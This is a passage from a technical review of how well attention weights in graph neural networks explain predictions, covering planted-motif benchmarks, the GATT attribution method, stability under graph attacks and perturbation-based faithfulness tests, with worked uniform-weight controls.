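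Wiegreffe and Pinter object to choosing adversarial weights separately for each text. Their objection is even stronger for the original GAT, because weights chosen separately for each node could rank two shared neighbours differently for different receiving nodes, which a single GAT head can never do.

Shuffling attention weights is uninformative when they are near-uniform, as on Cora, because swapping nearly equal weights can hardly change anything. PPI is a better dataset for testing attention as an explanation, because the attention weights there are uneven and learning them improves predictions.

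Removal tests need more care on graphs. A node can belong to many neighbourhoods, so deleting it can change many predictions at once, whereas a word in these experiments belongs to only one text. Cutting a single edge is closer to deleting a word, but in a model with several layers the edge can affect a prediction by more than one route.

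## Testing graph attention against planted explanations

Researchers can test attention on graphs in a way that is rarely possible with text, because they can build a graph in which they know what determines each label. They attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a larger graph, label the nodes by their place in the motif, and train a model. The motif is the planted explanation, so they then check whether its edges have the highest attention weights.

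The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen non-planted edge, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because AUC depends only on the order of the weights, a layer that gives planted edges 0.2501 and all others 0.2499 scores 1, even though it computes almost a plain average.

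### The attention baseline in GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a method that explains one prediction of a trained model at a time. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, keeping the predicted class probable while penalising large explanations. They compared it with attention weights and with gradients on four kinds of synthetic graph:

- BA-Shapes has 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, some of them highly connected hubs.
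- BA-Community joins two such graphs and adds node features.
- Tree-Cycles has 80 six-node rings attached to a binary tree.
- Tree-Grid has three-by-three grids in place of the rings.

GNNExplainer's accuracy at finding the planted edges was 17.1% higher than the baselines' on average, and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, at least one baseline scored no more than 0.70 on Tree-Grid. These margins cover attention and gradients together, so they do not show how far behind attention was.

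The comparison also involves two different models. Ying and colleagues trained a separate GAT for the attention baseline, so a low score could mean that the GAT had not learned the task well.

They averaged each edge's attention weight over all the layers into one number. Their description of this step does not mention heads. They point out the drawback that an edge gets the same number whichever node's prediction it is supposed to explain.

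The average also includes weights that cannot affect the prediction. Suppose a two-layer GAT classifies node A in a graph where A is connected to B and B is connected to C. Information from C reaches A by moving to B in the first layer and to A in the second. The weight that B gives C in the second layer changes only B's output, yet it makes up half of the average for that edge. Multiplying the weights along each path to A would exclude such weights.

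### What equal weights would score

A standard GAT cannot solve some of these tasks at all. Ying and colleagues describe BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles as having no node features. If every node therefore starts with the same vector, all the attention scores in a neighbourhood are equal, and so are the weights. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector again, so the nodes remain identical after every layer. Whatever its parameters, the GAT makes the same prediction for every node and has exactly uniform attention. (A GCN avoids this because its weights need not sum to one, which lets node degree affect the output.)

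Whether this happened to Ying and colleagues' baseline depends on the inputs and normalisation their GAT used. The same problem could also explain why Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, left GAT out of their tests on two synthetic datasets, where GAT's accuracy was poor.

Uniform weights do not necessarily score 0.5, however. They are tied within a neighbourhood but larger around low-degree nodes. If an edge's score is the average of its weights in both directions, it equals

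$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n_i} + \frac{1}{n_j}\Big)$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the sizes of the two nodes' closed neighbourhoods. The table gives the results for three of the motifs, assuming that every node in the random base graph has ten neighbours. It ignores the edges that attach the motifs and any random edges.

| Motif and base graph | Scores of planted edges | Scores of other edges | AUC |
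|---|---|---|---|
| House, random graph | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Six-node ring, binary tree | 0.33 | 0.25 or 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Three-by-three grid, binary tree | 0.23 or 0.29 | 0.25 or 0.38 | 0.33 |

About half the edges in a binary tree lead to a leaf, which has only one neighbour. These edges score 0.38 and outrank every edge in the ring or the grid. The houses outrank the random graph simply because their nodes have fewer neighbours.

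A layer that has learned nothing could therefore have an attention AUC above 0.8 on houses and below 0.5 on grids. The exact values would differ in a real benchmark, where researchers usually score only the edges within a few steps of the node they are explaining.

*Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) ranked nodes using only powers of the GCN's fixed weight matrix, without a trained model. This ranking found the nodes of planted motifs with scores of 90.4% to 99.9%, so a high score on these benchmarks need not come from anything a model has learned. The result does not isolate the effect of degree, because the ranking also depends on closeness to the explained node.

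A uniform-weight control would reveal the problem. Researchers can replace the trained weights with uniform weights of $1/n_i$, repeat the same averaging, and report both AUCs. They can also multiply each weight by $n_i$ before ranking the edges, so that uniform weights all become 1 and their AUC is 0.5.

### Molecules with known answers

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues tested attention on molecules and on three of Ying and colleagues' synthetic datasets. In one task, the model had to detect whether a molecule contained both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, and the atoms in those groups were the planted explanation. The datasets contained equal numbers of molecules with both groups, either one alone, and neither, so the presence of one group did not predict the presence of the other.

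They trained 195 configurations for each combination of model, task and explanation method, and scored the most accurate 10%. All of these had predictive performance above 95%, so the explanations came from models that had learned their tasks.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues conclude that attention "performed poorly". The best method overall was class activation mapping, which multiplies each node's final vector by the output weights for the predicted class. Most other methods did worse on GATs than on other models, so attention's weak result may partly reflect the architecture. The researchers also note that they tried only one way of turning attention into an explanation.

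In that approach, they averaged the attention weights over layers and heads, although their models had only one head. The planted explanations consisted of atoms, so they then split each edge's score equally between its two atoms.

This last step changes how degree affects the ranking. With equal weights, an atom with many neighbours receives shares from many edges and tends to score highly. In fluorobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with one fluorine attached, and leaving out the hydrogens, the fluorine would get 0.38, its neighbouring carbon 0.96, and the other carbons 0.63 to 0.67. Nearly uniform attention would therefore rank fluorine last, even when fluorine was part of the answer.

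Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues included random scores as a control, but these do not reproduce the degree effect. They also report that untrained models gave chance-level explanations on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but an average over tasks can hide degree effects that raise the score on one task and lower it on another.

### Attention over nodes

Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied a different kind of attention. Their models give each node one weight, using a softmax over the whole graph, and drop nodes whose weights are below a threshold. Uniform attention would therefore give every node in a graph the same weight, whatever its degree.

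The tests used three tasks for which the ideal attention weights are known. In Colors, the model counts the green nodes, which should share all the attention equally. In Triangles, it counts triangles, and each node's ideal weight is proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to. In the third task, the model recognises handwritten digits from graphs of small image patches, and the patches that contain part of the digit should get all the weight.

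Knyazev and colleagues compared several ways of training the attention. Unsupervised attention learns only from the task, as in a GAT. Supervised attention also learns from the ideal weights. Weakly supervised attention learns from a substitute that requires no known answer. They train a model without attention, remove one node at a time, and calculate

$$\alpha_i^{\text{WS}} = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_j |y_j - y|}$$

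where $y$ is the prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ is the prediction without node $i$. A second model then learns to match these values with its attention weights.

The table gives results for their strongest type of network. Accuracies are percentages on test graphs that were larger or noisier than the training graphs. For the model without attention, the AUC comes from the removal scores.

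| Attention | Colors, larger graphs | Colors, larger graphs with new colours | Colors AUC | Triangles, larger graphs | Triangles AUC | Digits, noisy | Digits AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 | 0.998 | 30 | 0.79 | 80 | 0.72 |
| Unsupervised | 16 | 11 | 0.67 | 26 | 0.77 | 80 | 0.78 |
| Weakly supervised | 90 | 73 | 0.999 | 30 | 0.88 | 89 | 0.965 |
| Supervised | 94 | 75 | 0.998 | 48 | 0.96 | 92 | 1.00 |
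| Ideal weights supplied | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 99 | 1.00 | 95 | 1.00 |

On Colors, unsupervised attention was much worse than no attention. Removing nodes from the input graphs of a model without attention identified the green nodes almost perfectly, while the learned attention weights often failed to identify them.

The starting values were the main cause. In Colors, the attention parameters form a vector with three entries, and the best vector points toward green. Across 100 runs, unsupervised models succeeded only if their random starting vector pointed close to green, and Knyazev and colleagues never saw a model recover from a bad start. A random vector has a 25% chance of being within 60 degrees of the right direction in three dimensions, but only about a 2% chance in 16 dimensions.

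Training tends to reinforce poor initial attention weights because the gradient that reaches a node's features is multiplied by the node's attention weight. If an important node begins with a small weight, the rest of the model learns little from it, so training does less to raise the weight.

Accuracy on Colors approached 100% only when the attention was almost perfect, and it was already significantly lower at an attention AUC of 0.99. Knyazev and colleagues conclude that learned attention can be extremely powerful, but only when it is close to optimal. They could confirm this only partly on Triangles, where none of the learned attention was accurate enough.

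A high AUC did not guarantee high accuracy either. When supervised models kept a fixed share of the nodes instead of those above a threshold, their AUC on Colors was still 0.998, but their accuracy on graphs with new colours fell from 75% to 31%. The weights ranked the nodes correctly, but the models kept the wrong number of them.

These results do not transfer directly to GAT layers, which weight neighbours without dropping any, whereas in Knyazev and colleagues' models one bad set of weights can remove the evidence altogether. But the experiments show that attention trained only on the task can miss the planted part, even when the task is as simple as counting green nodes.

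### When the model uses other evidence

Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object that a model may not use the planted explanation. A faithful explanation would then score badly, because it would show what the model used instead. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, lists several ways such comparisons can go wrong, including redundant evidence, bias terms and weak models.

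The house motif, a square with a triangle on top, contains redundant evidence. If triangles are rare elsewhere, a model can recognise a house from its triangle alone. A faithful explanation would then highlight the triangle's three edges and give the motif's other three no more weight than the rest of the graph, for an AUC of 0.75. An explanation that highlighted all six edges would score 1 but misrepresent the model.

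A bias term can make one class the default. A model trained to distinguish houses from grids might detect only houses and predict "grid" whenever it detects none, in which case nothing in the grid would explain the prediction.

Evidence against a prediction causes a further problem for attention. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes a one-layer model that predicts, with perfect accuracy, whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. For a node with five red neighbours and three blue ones, the red edges support the prediction and the blue edges count against it. GNNExplainer gives the blue edges a score of zero, while gradients recover the correct signs.

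A GAT could also solve this task by giving all eight neighbours equal weights and comparing the colours in the average. Its weights would correctly show that every neighbour counted equally, but they would score 0.5 because they are the same for red and blue neighbours. The information about which edges helped is in the vectors that the weights multiply.

### What the planted test can still show

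The objection matters less if researchers first show that the model depends on the planted part. High accuracy is evidence of this, particularly if the task leaves few shortcuts, as in one of Faber and colleagues' own datasets. There, each node's label depends on its distance from an infected node, and the planted explanation is the path between them. For this task, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* excludes nodes with several possible paths and nodes five or more steps away, which have no planted explanation. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* comes with code for two kinds of graph convolution, neither of which uses attention, so researchers would have to add a GAT to test one on these datasets.

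Amara and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which they remove the planted edges from the training and test graphs, fine-tune the model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. High accuracy after fine-tuning would show that the task does not require the planted edges, but not that the original model ignored them. Retraining a model with equal attention weights has a similar limitation.

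The planted explanations did poorly in Amara and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning. When models received only the planted part of each graph, its faithfulness score was about 0.5 out of 1 on all but one of the datasets with a planted explanation. On one synthetic dataset, randomly chosen edges scored highest. These results could mean that the models used other evidence or that the cut-down graphs were too unlike the training data, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

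Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues instead controlled what their models learned. They labelled molecules by whether they contained one chemical group, then made a second group appear with it more and more often in the training data. As the models got better at detecting the pair, faithful explanations should have increasingly highlighted both groups. This tests whether an explanation follows a known change in the model, rather than whether it matches a fixed answer.

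Even when the planted part is the right standard, an average score can make individual explanations look better than they are. On the infection task, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found fairly high overall agreement with the planted paths, but the example explanations it shows are hard to match to the paths by eye. When the planted part is small, AUC can be high even if many irrelevant edges rank above it. If a path has three edges and the rest of the graph has 1,000, an AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 50 irrelevant edges rank above each path edge.

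## Testing graph attention by perturbing the graph

Planted explanations exist mainly for synthetic graphs. On a real graph, researchers can instead weaken or remove an edge and see how much a node's prediction changes. If attention weights explain the prediction, weakening or removing the edges with the highest attributions should change it the most.

The test needs one number for each edge and each prediction. Averaging the attention weights over layers, as in Ying and colleagues' baseline, doesn't provide this. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that does, called GATT. It traces the weights along every path to the target node, the node whose prediction needs explaining.

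### From attention weights to edge attributions

In a model with several layers, information can cross the same edge at different stages on its way to the target. For each crossing, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the later weights on the path. It then adds up the products.

Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-layer GAT, for the edge from node 40 to the target, node 27. Information can cross this edge in the second layer, where node 27 gives node 40 a weight of 0.25. It can also cross in the first layer, where the weight is 0.9, and then stay at node 27 in the second layer, where node 27 gives itself a weight of 0.25. The attribution is

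$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

Averaging the two layers' weights would give 0.575, because it ignores the loss of information in the second layer.

Let $A^{(m)}_{ji}$ be the weight that node $j$ gives node $i$ in layer $m$. For a model with $L$ layers, the attribution of the edge from $i$ to $j$ for target $v$ is

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\; A^{(m)}_{ji}$$

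For the last layer, $m = L$, the product in brackets is the identity matrix, so only edges into the target count.

The formula also describes a random walk that starts at the target and moves back one layer at each step, using the attention weights as probabilities. An edge's attribution is the expected number of times the walk crosses it. The attributions for one target, including those for self-loops, therefore add up to the number of layers.

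GATT needs no training of its own. It took about 15 minutes for 10,000 nodes of ogbn-arxiv, compared with more than eight hours for GNNExplainer. But it uses only the attention weights and leaves out the vectors they multiply.

### How well GATT predicts changes in confidence

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on single-head GATs and GATv2s, using four citation networks and three networks of university web pages. For each dataset, they chose 100 target nodes at random. They weakened each edge that could affect a target, one at a time, and measured how far the probability of the target's predicted class fell.

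The table gives the Pearson correlation between an edge's attribution and this fall in confidence for two-layer models. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, averaged weights | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Citeseer | 0.852 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
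| Pubmed | 0.881 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.779 | 0.079 | 0.055 | −0.059 |
| Cornell | 0.809 | 0.339 | 0.266 | 0.021 |
| Texas | 0.782 | 0.368 | 0.080 | −0.041 |
| Wisconsin | 0.690 | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.056 |

GATT did much better than averaged weights on every dataset, but its correlations for GATv2 were low. The GATv2 results were more favourable when Shin and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the attributions identified edges that changed the predicted class. On Cora, GATT had an AUC of 0.976 for GAT and 0.962 for GATv2.

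Some of the high correlations depend on a few edges with large effects. On ogbn-arxiv, GATT's Pearson correlation for GAT was 0.779, but its Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.26, so GATT separated a few influential edges from the rest but did not rank the full set of edges well.

Shin and colleagues also removed each of GATT's two main features in turn. One variant sums an edge's weights over all its crossings without multiplying them by the later weights. The other keeps the multiplication but averages over the crossings instead of summing. The table shows the correlations with the fall in GAT's confidence.

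| Dataset | Layers | GATT | No multiplication | Average over crossings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.811 | 0.177 |
| Cora | 3 | 0.862 | 0.639 | 0.690 | 0.097 |
| Citeseer | 2 | 0.852 | 0.806 | 0.476 | 0.310 |
| Citeseer | 3 | 0.871 | 0.667 | 0.820 | 0.211 |
| Pubmed | 2 | 0.881 | 0.768 | 0.592 | 0.165 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.849 | 0.420 | 0.830 | 0.059 |

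Both features help, but either one alone gives a large improvement over averaged weights. For example, adding up the crossings without multiplying raises the correlation on two-layer Cora from 0.177 to 0.771. The number of crossings depends only on the graph and the number of layers, so this part of the method does not depend on what the model learns.

### What equal weights would score

If every weight in the example were 0.25, the attribution would be

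$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.3125$$

This number depends only on the number of neighbours. When the weights are equal, the same is true of every GATT attribution, because the random walk moves to each member of a neighbourhood with the same probability.

Equal weights can still give very different attributions. Suppose the target has a closed neighbourhood of four. One of its neighbours has a closed neighbourhood of five, and another has a closed neighbourhood of two. In a two-layer model with equal weights, edges into these nodes would score as follows:

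| Method | Edge into the target | Edge into the neighbour with five members | Edge into the neighbour with two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.313 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| No multiplication | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Average over crossings | 0.156 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Averaged weights | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

GATT gives the highest score to edges into the target. These edges usually have the most influence, because the target's weights dilute information from further away. Averaged weights give the highest score to edges into the neighbour with two members. GATT could therefore be better than averaged weights at predicting which edges matter, even when the attention weights are equal.

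Recomputing GATT with equal attention weights would test this. Shin and colleagues do not report this control in the paper or its appendices. They compare GATT with averaged attention weights and random scores and, on synthetic data, with other explanation methods.

If the trained weights are nearly equal, as Li and colleagues found on Cora, the trained and equal-weight versions of GATT will give almost the same attributions, which will correlate almost equally with the changes in confidence. Shin and colleagues do not report how even their models' weights were, so this remains an inference, but two other results support it.

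Shin and colleagues took one head from each layer of a three-layer GAT with four heads and compared different choices. The standard deviation of the correlation across these choices was only 0.0003 on Cora and 0.0002 on Citeseer and Pubmed, and they conclude that the heads probably had similar attention. Near-uniform weights are a simple explanation for this similarity, since the heads start from different random values.

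The other comes from Wisconsin, where the GAT trained for 50 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001. With the Adam optimiser and one update per pass, this moves each parameter by roughly 0.005. The first layer's attention parameters typically start at a size of about 0.18, so they would have stayed close to their random starting values. GATT nevertheless reached a correlation of 0.69. Training can therefore have had little effect on the preferences in the attention vector, although this does not make the attributions wrong.

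A stricter test would compare only edges into the same node. If the attention weights were equal, these edges would all have the same GATT score, so any correlation among them must come from differences in the weights.

### GATT on planted explanations

Shin and colleagues also tested GATT on two of the synthetic tasks with planted explanations, BA-Shapes (the houses) and Infection (the paths from infected nodes). The table gives AUCs for three-layer models.

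| Model | Task | GATT | Averaged weights | Gradient saliency | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | BA-Shapes | 0.959 | 0.798 | 0.956 | 0.892 | 0.498 |
| GAT | Infection | 0.998 | 0.879 | 0.824 | 0.927 | 0.481 |
| GATv2 | BA-Shapes | 0.962 | 0.788 | 0.963 | 0.932 | 0.498 |
| GATv2 | Infection | 0.863 | 0.472 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.500 |

BA-Shapes is a weak test of learned attention. The target node is inside a house, so a method that favours nearby edges will find much of the motif. Shin and colleagues note that GATT emphasised the closest edges even within the house. Averaged weights can also score well without any learning, because nodes in the houses have low degrees.

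Infection is a better test, since equal weights cannot distinguish the infected neighbour from the others, but they can still produce a fairly high AUC. Suppose every node has three neighbours, the graph has no loops, and the score covers only edges that lead towards the target. For a three-layer model with equal weights, GATT's AUC would be 0.95 for paths of one edge, 0.86 for two, and 0.67 for three.

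The GAT result of 0.998 is above all of these, which suggests that its learned weights helped identify the path. The first-layer weight of 0.9 in the worked example also comes from this task, so attention there was far from uniform. GATv2's 0.863 is within the range that equal weights could produce, although the model classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly. Running the control on the actual graph would show whether GATv2's learned weights helped identify the path.

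### What happens when a score becomes zero

Shin and colleagues weakened edges instead of deleting them, because deletion can produce a graph unlike the training data. They set the edge's attention score to zero before softmax and then recalculated the weights. If the old score is $e$ and the old weight is $\alpha$, the new weight $\alpha'$ satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha'}{1-\alpha'} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\exp(-e)$$

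The change therefore depends on the score's absolute value, which otherwise has no effect on the model's output. Setting one of four equal scores to zero can have very different effects:

| All four scores | Weight before | Weight after setting its score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.248 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The layer gives the same output in all four cases before the change. But the test almost removes the edge in the first case, has almost no effect in the next two, and makes the edge dominant in the last. Even an influential edge may therefore appear not to matter when scores are close to zero, and if its score is negative, the test strengthens the edge instead of weakening it.

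Some of the models may have had such small scores that the test rarely changed a prediction. Random attributions should have an AUC of about 0.5, but for the two-layer GATv2 on Pubmed their AUC was 0.13. This would be very unlikely unless only a few edges had changed the predicted class. GATT's AUC of 0.997 for the same model is probably based on those few edges.

### Why GATT works less well for GATv2

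Shin and colleagues attribute GATv2's lower correlations to its attention rule, arguing that GAT's shared ranking of neighbours makes its weights better predictors of changes in the output. They did not test this. Lower accuracy does not explain the gap on Cora, where the two-layer GATv2 was slightly more accurate than the GAT (82.9% compared with 82.0%).

Negative scores are another possible cause. GAT's final LeakyReLU shrinks a score of −2 to −0.4, but a GATv2 score can stay at −2. Setting these scores to zero multiplies the odds in the formula above by 1.5 for GAT and 7.4 for GATv2, so the test could strengthen GATv2's edges much more.

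Shin and colleagues' result for a version of SuperGAT, the model that Kim and Oh introduced, counts against this. This version multiplies the GAT score by a number between 0 and 1, so its negative scores are even smaller in magnitude than GAT's for the same parameters, but GATT's correlation on Cora was only 0.13. Like GATv2, the model can rank neighbours differently for different receivers, which fits Shin and colleagues' explanation better.

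The difference between correlation and AUC is another clue. Lowering one neighbour's weight raises the others, so the model's confidence can rise as well as fall. Suppose four neighbours each have an attention score of 1 before the softmax, and their contributions to the predicted class are 4, 3, 3 and 2. Setting the first neighbour's attention score to zero lowers the class score from 3 to about 2.81, setting the last one's to zero raises it to about 3.19, and setting either of the other two to zero leaves it unchanged.

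When the scores are equal, these changes always cancel out across a neighbourhood, so an edge's position in the graph can predict how large a change will be, but not whether confidence will rise or fall. This would produce a high AUC for changed predictions and a low correlation with falling confidence, as observed with GATv2.

GAT's high correlation therefore needs another explanation. Perhaps the neighbours with higher scores also supported the prediction more strongly, so lowering their weights reduced confidence. The attention scores would then be informative even if the weights were nearly equal. The code may also have lowered a weight without raising the others. Weakening any supporting neighbour would then reduce confidence, and position alone could produce a high correlation. Repeating the test with actual edge removal, for both models, would help distinguish these explanations.

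### Stable attention

Another approach is to change the graph and see whether the attention weights stay similar. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that attention cannot be a reliable explanation if a small change to the graph alters which neighbours rank highest. Their definition of stable attention has four conditions:

- Its $k$ highest-weighted entries mostly match those of the original attention.
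- These entries stay mostly the same when small noise is added to the weights.
- The predictions stay close to those of the original model.
- The predictions also change little when small noise is added to the weights.

Two of these conditions compare the new attention with the original model, and the other two concern noise. None of them requires a highly weighted neighbour to have more influence on the prediction. If the original weights are misleading, the first condition preserves the problem.

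To find such weights, Hu and colleagues minimise

$$D(\tilde y, y) + \lambda_1 L_k(w, \tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le R} D(\tilde y, \tilde y_\delta) + \lambda_3 \max_{\|\rho\| \le R} L_k(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho)$$

Here $w$ and $y$ are the original weights and predictions, $\tilde w$ and $\tilde y$ are the new ones, and $\tilde y_\delta$ is the new prediction after adding noise $\delta$ to the weights. $D$ measures the difference between predictions. $L_k$ is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights over the top $k$ entries of each, divided by $2k$.

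The last term is meant to make the explanation stable, but as printed it is constant. The difference between $\tilde w$ and $\tilde w + \rho$ is just $\rho$, so the term's largest possible value is $R/k$ whatever the attention weights are. This assumes that the size of the noise is the sum of its absolute values, as in the experiments. The term therefore has no effect on training.

The ablation results for GAT fit this. Without the last term, F1 after an attack on the Amazon-Photo graph was 0.859 instead of 0.864, and attention changed by almost the same amount. Any gain in stability therefore probably comes from the other terms.

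For the attack, Hu and colleagues added 20 nodes with random edges and chose the new nodes' features to disrupt the model as much as possible. The table compares their method, FGAI, with ordinary GAT and two general defences. The change in attention is a Jensen–Shannon divergence divided by the number of edges, in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Dataset | Method | Change in attention | F1 before attack | F1 after attack |
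|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | GAT | 6.67 | 0.821 | 0.236 |
| | Layer normalisation | 1.45 | 0.443 | 0.439 |
| | Adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.845 | 0.823 |
| | FGAI | 1.38 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
| Coauthor-CS | GAT | 22.9 | 0.901 | 0.634 |
| | Layer normalisation | 5.10 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| | Adversarial training | 13.4 | 0.907 | 0.840 |
| | FGAI | 5.17 | 0.899 | 0.891 |

FGAI kept its accuracy after the attack, which is useful whether or not its attention weights explain its predictions. Layer normalisation made attention about as stable as FGAI did, but the resulting predictions were much worse, so a model can have stable attention weights and still predict poorly.

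The attack may have been larger than Hu and colleagues suggest. They call it slight and report 20 random edges. In a two-layer model, 20 edges on Amazon-Photo would typically reach about 600 of its 7,650 nodes, too few to lower F1 from 0.821 to 0.236. They may mean 20 edges for each new node.

### Stability and equal weights

Exactly equal attention weights stay the same when node features change, because they depend only on the number of neighbours. They also give no information about which neighbour matters. A small change in attention can therefore mean that the layer already weighted all neighbours equally.

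A ranking of nearly equal weights is much less stable. If four weights are 0.254, 0.249, 0.246 and 0.251, changing one of them by 0.004 can change which neighbour ranks first. The divergence in the table would barely change, while the overlap between the top neighbours could fall from one to zero. How stable near-uniform attention looks therefore depends on the measure.

Hu and colleagues' choice of $k$ makes the overlap less informative about individual neighbourhoods. They rank the weights of all edges together and set $k$ to about half the number of edges. Since weights are larger around nodes with few neighbours, much of this top half would stay the same even if every node weighted its neighbours equally.

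Their removal test has the same problem. They removed up to half of all edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest attention weights, measured how many correct predictions survived, and fitted a straight line to the results. For ordinary GAT on the original Amazon-Photo graph, the slope was −1.28 when they removed the highest-weighted edges first and −0.38 when they removed the lowest-weighted first.

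Equal weights could also produce such a difference. Suppose 100 nodes have one neighbour each, and one hub has 100 neighbours. Removing the 100 highest-weighted incoming edges cuts each of the 100 nodes off from its only neighbour, while removing the 100 lowest-weighted edges affects only the hub. Hu and colleagues do not report a uniform-weight control for this test either.

After the attack, removing the lowest-weighted edges raised ordinary GAT's accuracy on Amazon-Photo. Hu and colleagues take this as a complete loss of interpretability. The result does show that some low-weighted edges influenced the model's predictions. But if many of those edges carried the attack, the model had also given harmful information less weight than useful information. With FGAI, both before and after the attack, accuracy fell slowly when low-weighted edges were removed first and quickly when high-weighted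 edges were removed first.

### How the perturbation changes the verdict

The choice of perturbation can change which of two explanation methods scores as more faithful. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022, *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*) used an explanation to predict how a model's output would change, then measured the average squared error of these predictions under different kinds of noise. They tested GCNs, which don't use attention, so their results are about the faithfulness measure and not about attention weights. The table gives the errors (lower is better) on Cora.

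| Method | Small random changes to features | Random changes to edge weights | Random edge deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, selected edges only | 0.07 | 3.81 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer, all edges with scores | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.38 |

Gradient saliency was more than 100 times better than the scored version of GNNExplainer when edge weights changed by up to 0.5. When the test instead deleted edges with a probability of 0.5, gradient saliency's error was more than three times as large as GNNExplainer's. Both results are valid because the tests measure responses to different kinds of change. A gradient describes small changes around the original graph, so it need not predict what happens after many deletions.

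Removing an explanation from the graph and keeping only the explanation can also give different results. An explanation is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the selected part of the graph alone, and necessary if removing that part changes the prediction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) measured both properties for models that produce their own explanations, and compared those explanations with random subgraphs of the same size.

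On Ba2Motif, a synthetic dataset, keeping only the explanation from a model called PIGNN+T changed whether the prediction was correct in 21% of cases, compared with 57% for a random subgraph, so the explanation preserved predictions much better than chance. But removing the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in 58% of cases, compared with 56% for a random subgraph. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, another model had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did random subgraphs.

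*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) scores explanations by the harmonic mean of their sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. If a graph contains two houses and either is enough for the model's prediction, an explanation with only one house is sufficient but not necessary, so it scores zero. The measure therefore favours explanations that cover every cause over the smallest sufficient one.

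After a large deletion, the model's output may change because the remaining graph is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that this can make standard removal scores disagree with a formal definition of a good explanation. It proposes removing a random fraction of the selected part instead, which keeps the altered graph closer to the original.

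In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) argue that even a small removal can be unfamiliar to the model. They fine-tune the model on inputs with random parts missing, then limit the test to removals of a similar size. In their experiments on images, time series and text, random explanations sometimes scored better on standard removal tests than explanations that matched the known answer. However, fine-tuning changes the model, so the new version may not use the same evidence as the original.

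*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) is more cautious and uses removal scores only to compare methods under the same procedure. These comparisons still need a suitable baseline. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compares the effect of an explanation's top 10% of edges with that of random edges. Only three of the methods it tested had an average advantage above 14 points. Random edges are a useful minimum standard, but they do not control for distance from the target or node degree. Equal attention weights control for both.

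### Making attention less even

Some researchers have tried to make attention more faithful by training it to be uneven. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) adds a penalty on attention entropy to models that coordinate several agents. With the penalty, attention gave the most faithful explanations of any combination in the study. Without it, GNNExplainer's explanations were more faithful than attention's. The penalty changes the model as well as its explanation, so the result does not show that the original attention was faithful.

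Uneven edge scores do not by themselves show that an explanation is faithful to the model. *i-WiViG* (2025), a study of image models that use graphs, compares the spread of edge scores with a faithfulness test that inserts and deletes parts of the input. On one dataset, a method called GSAT gave almost every edge a score of 0.50, and its faithfulness score was −0.1. On another, GSAT and GNNExplainer had similar spreads, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13, but only GNNExplainer's scores tracked changes in the prediction, with a faithfulness score of 0.22 compared with 0.0 for GSAT.

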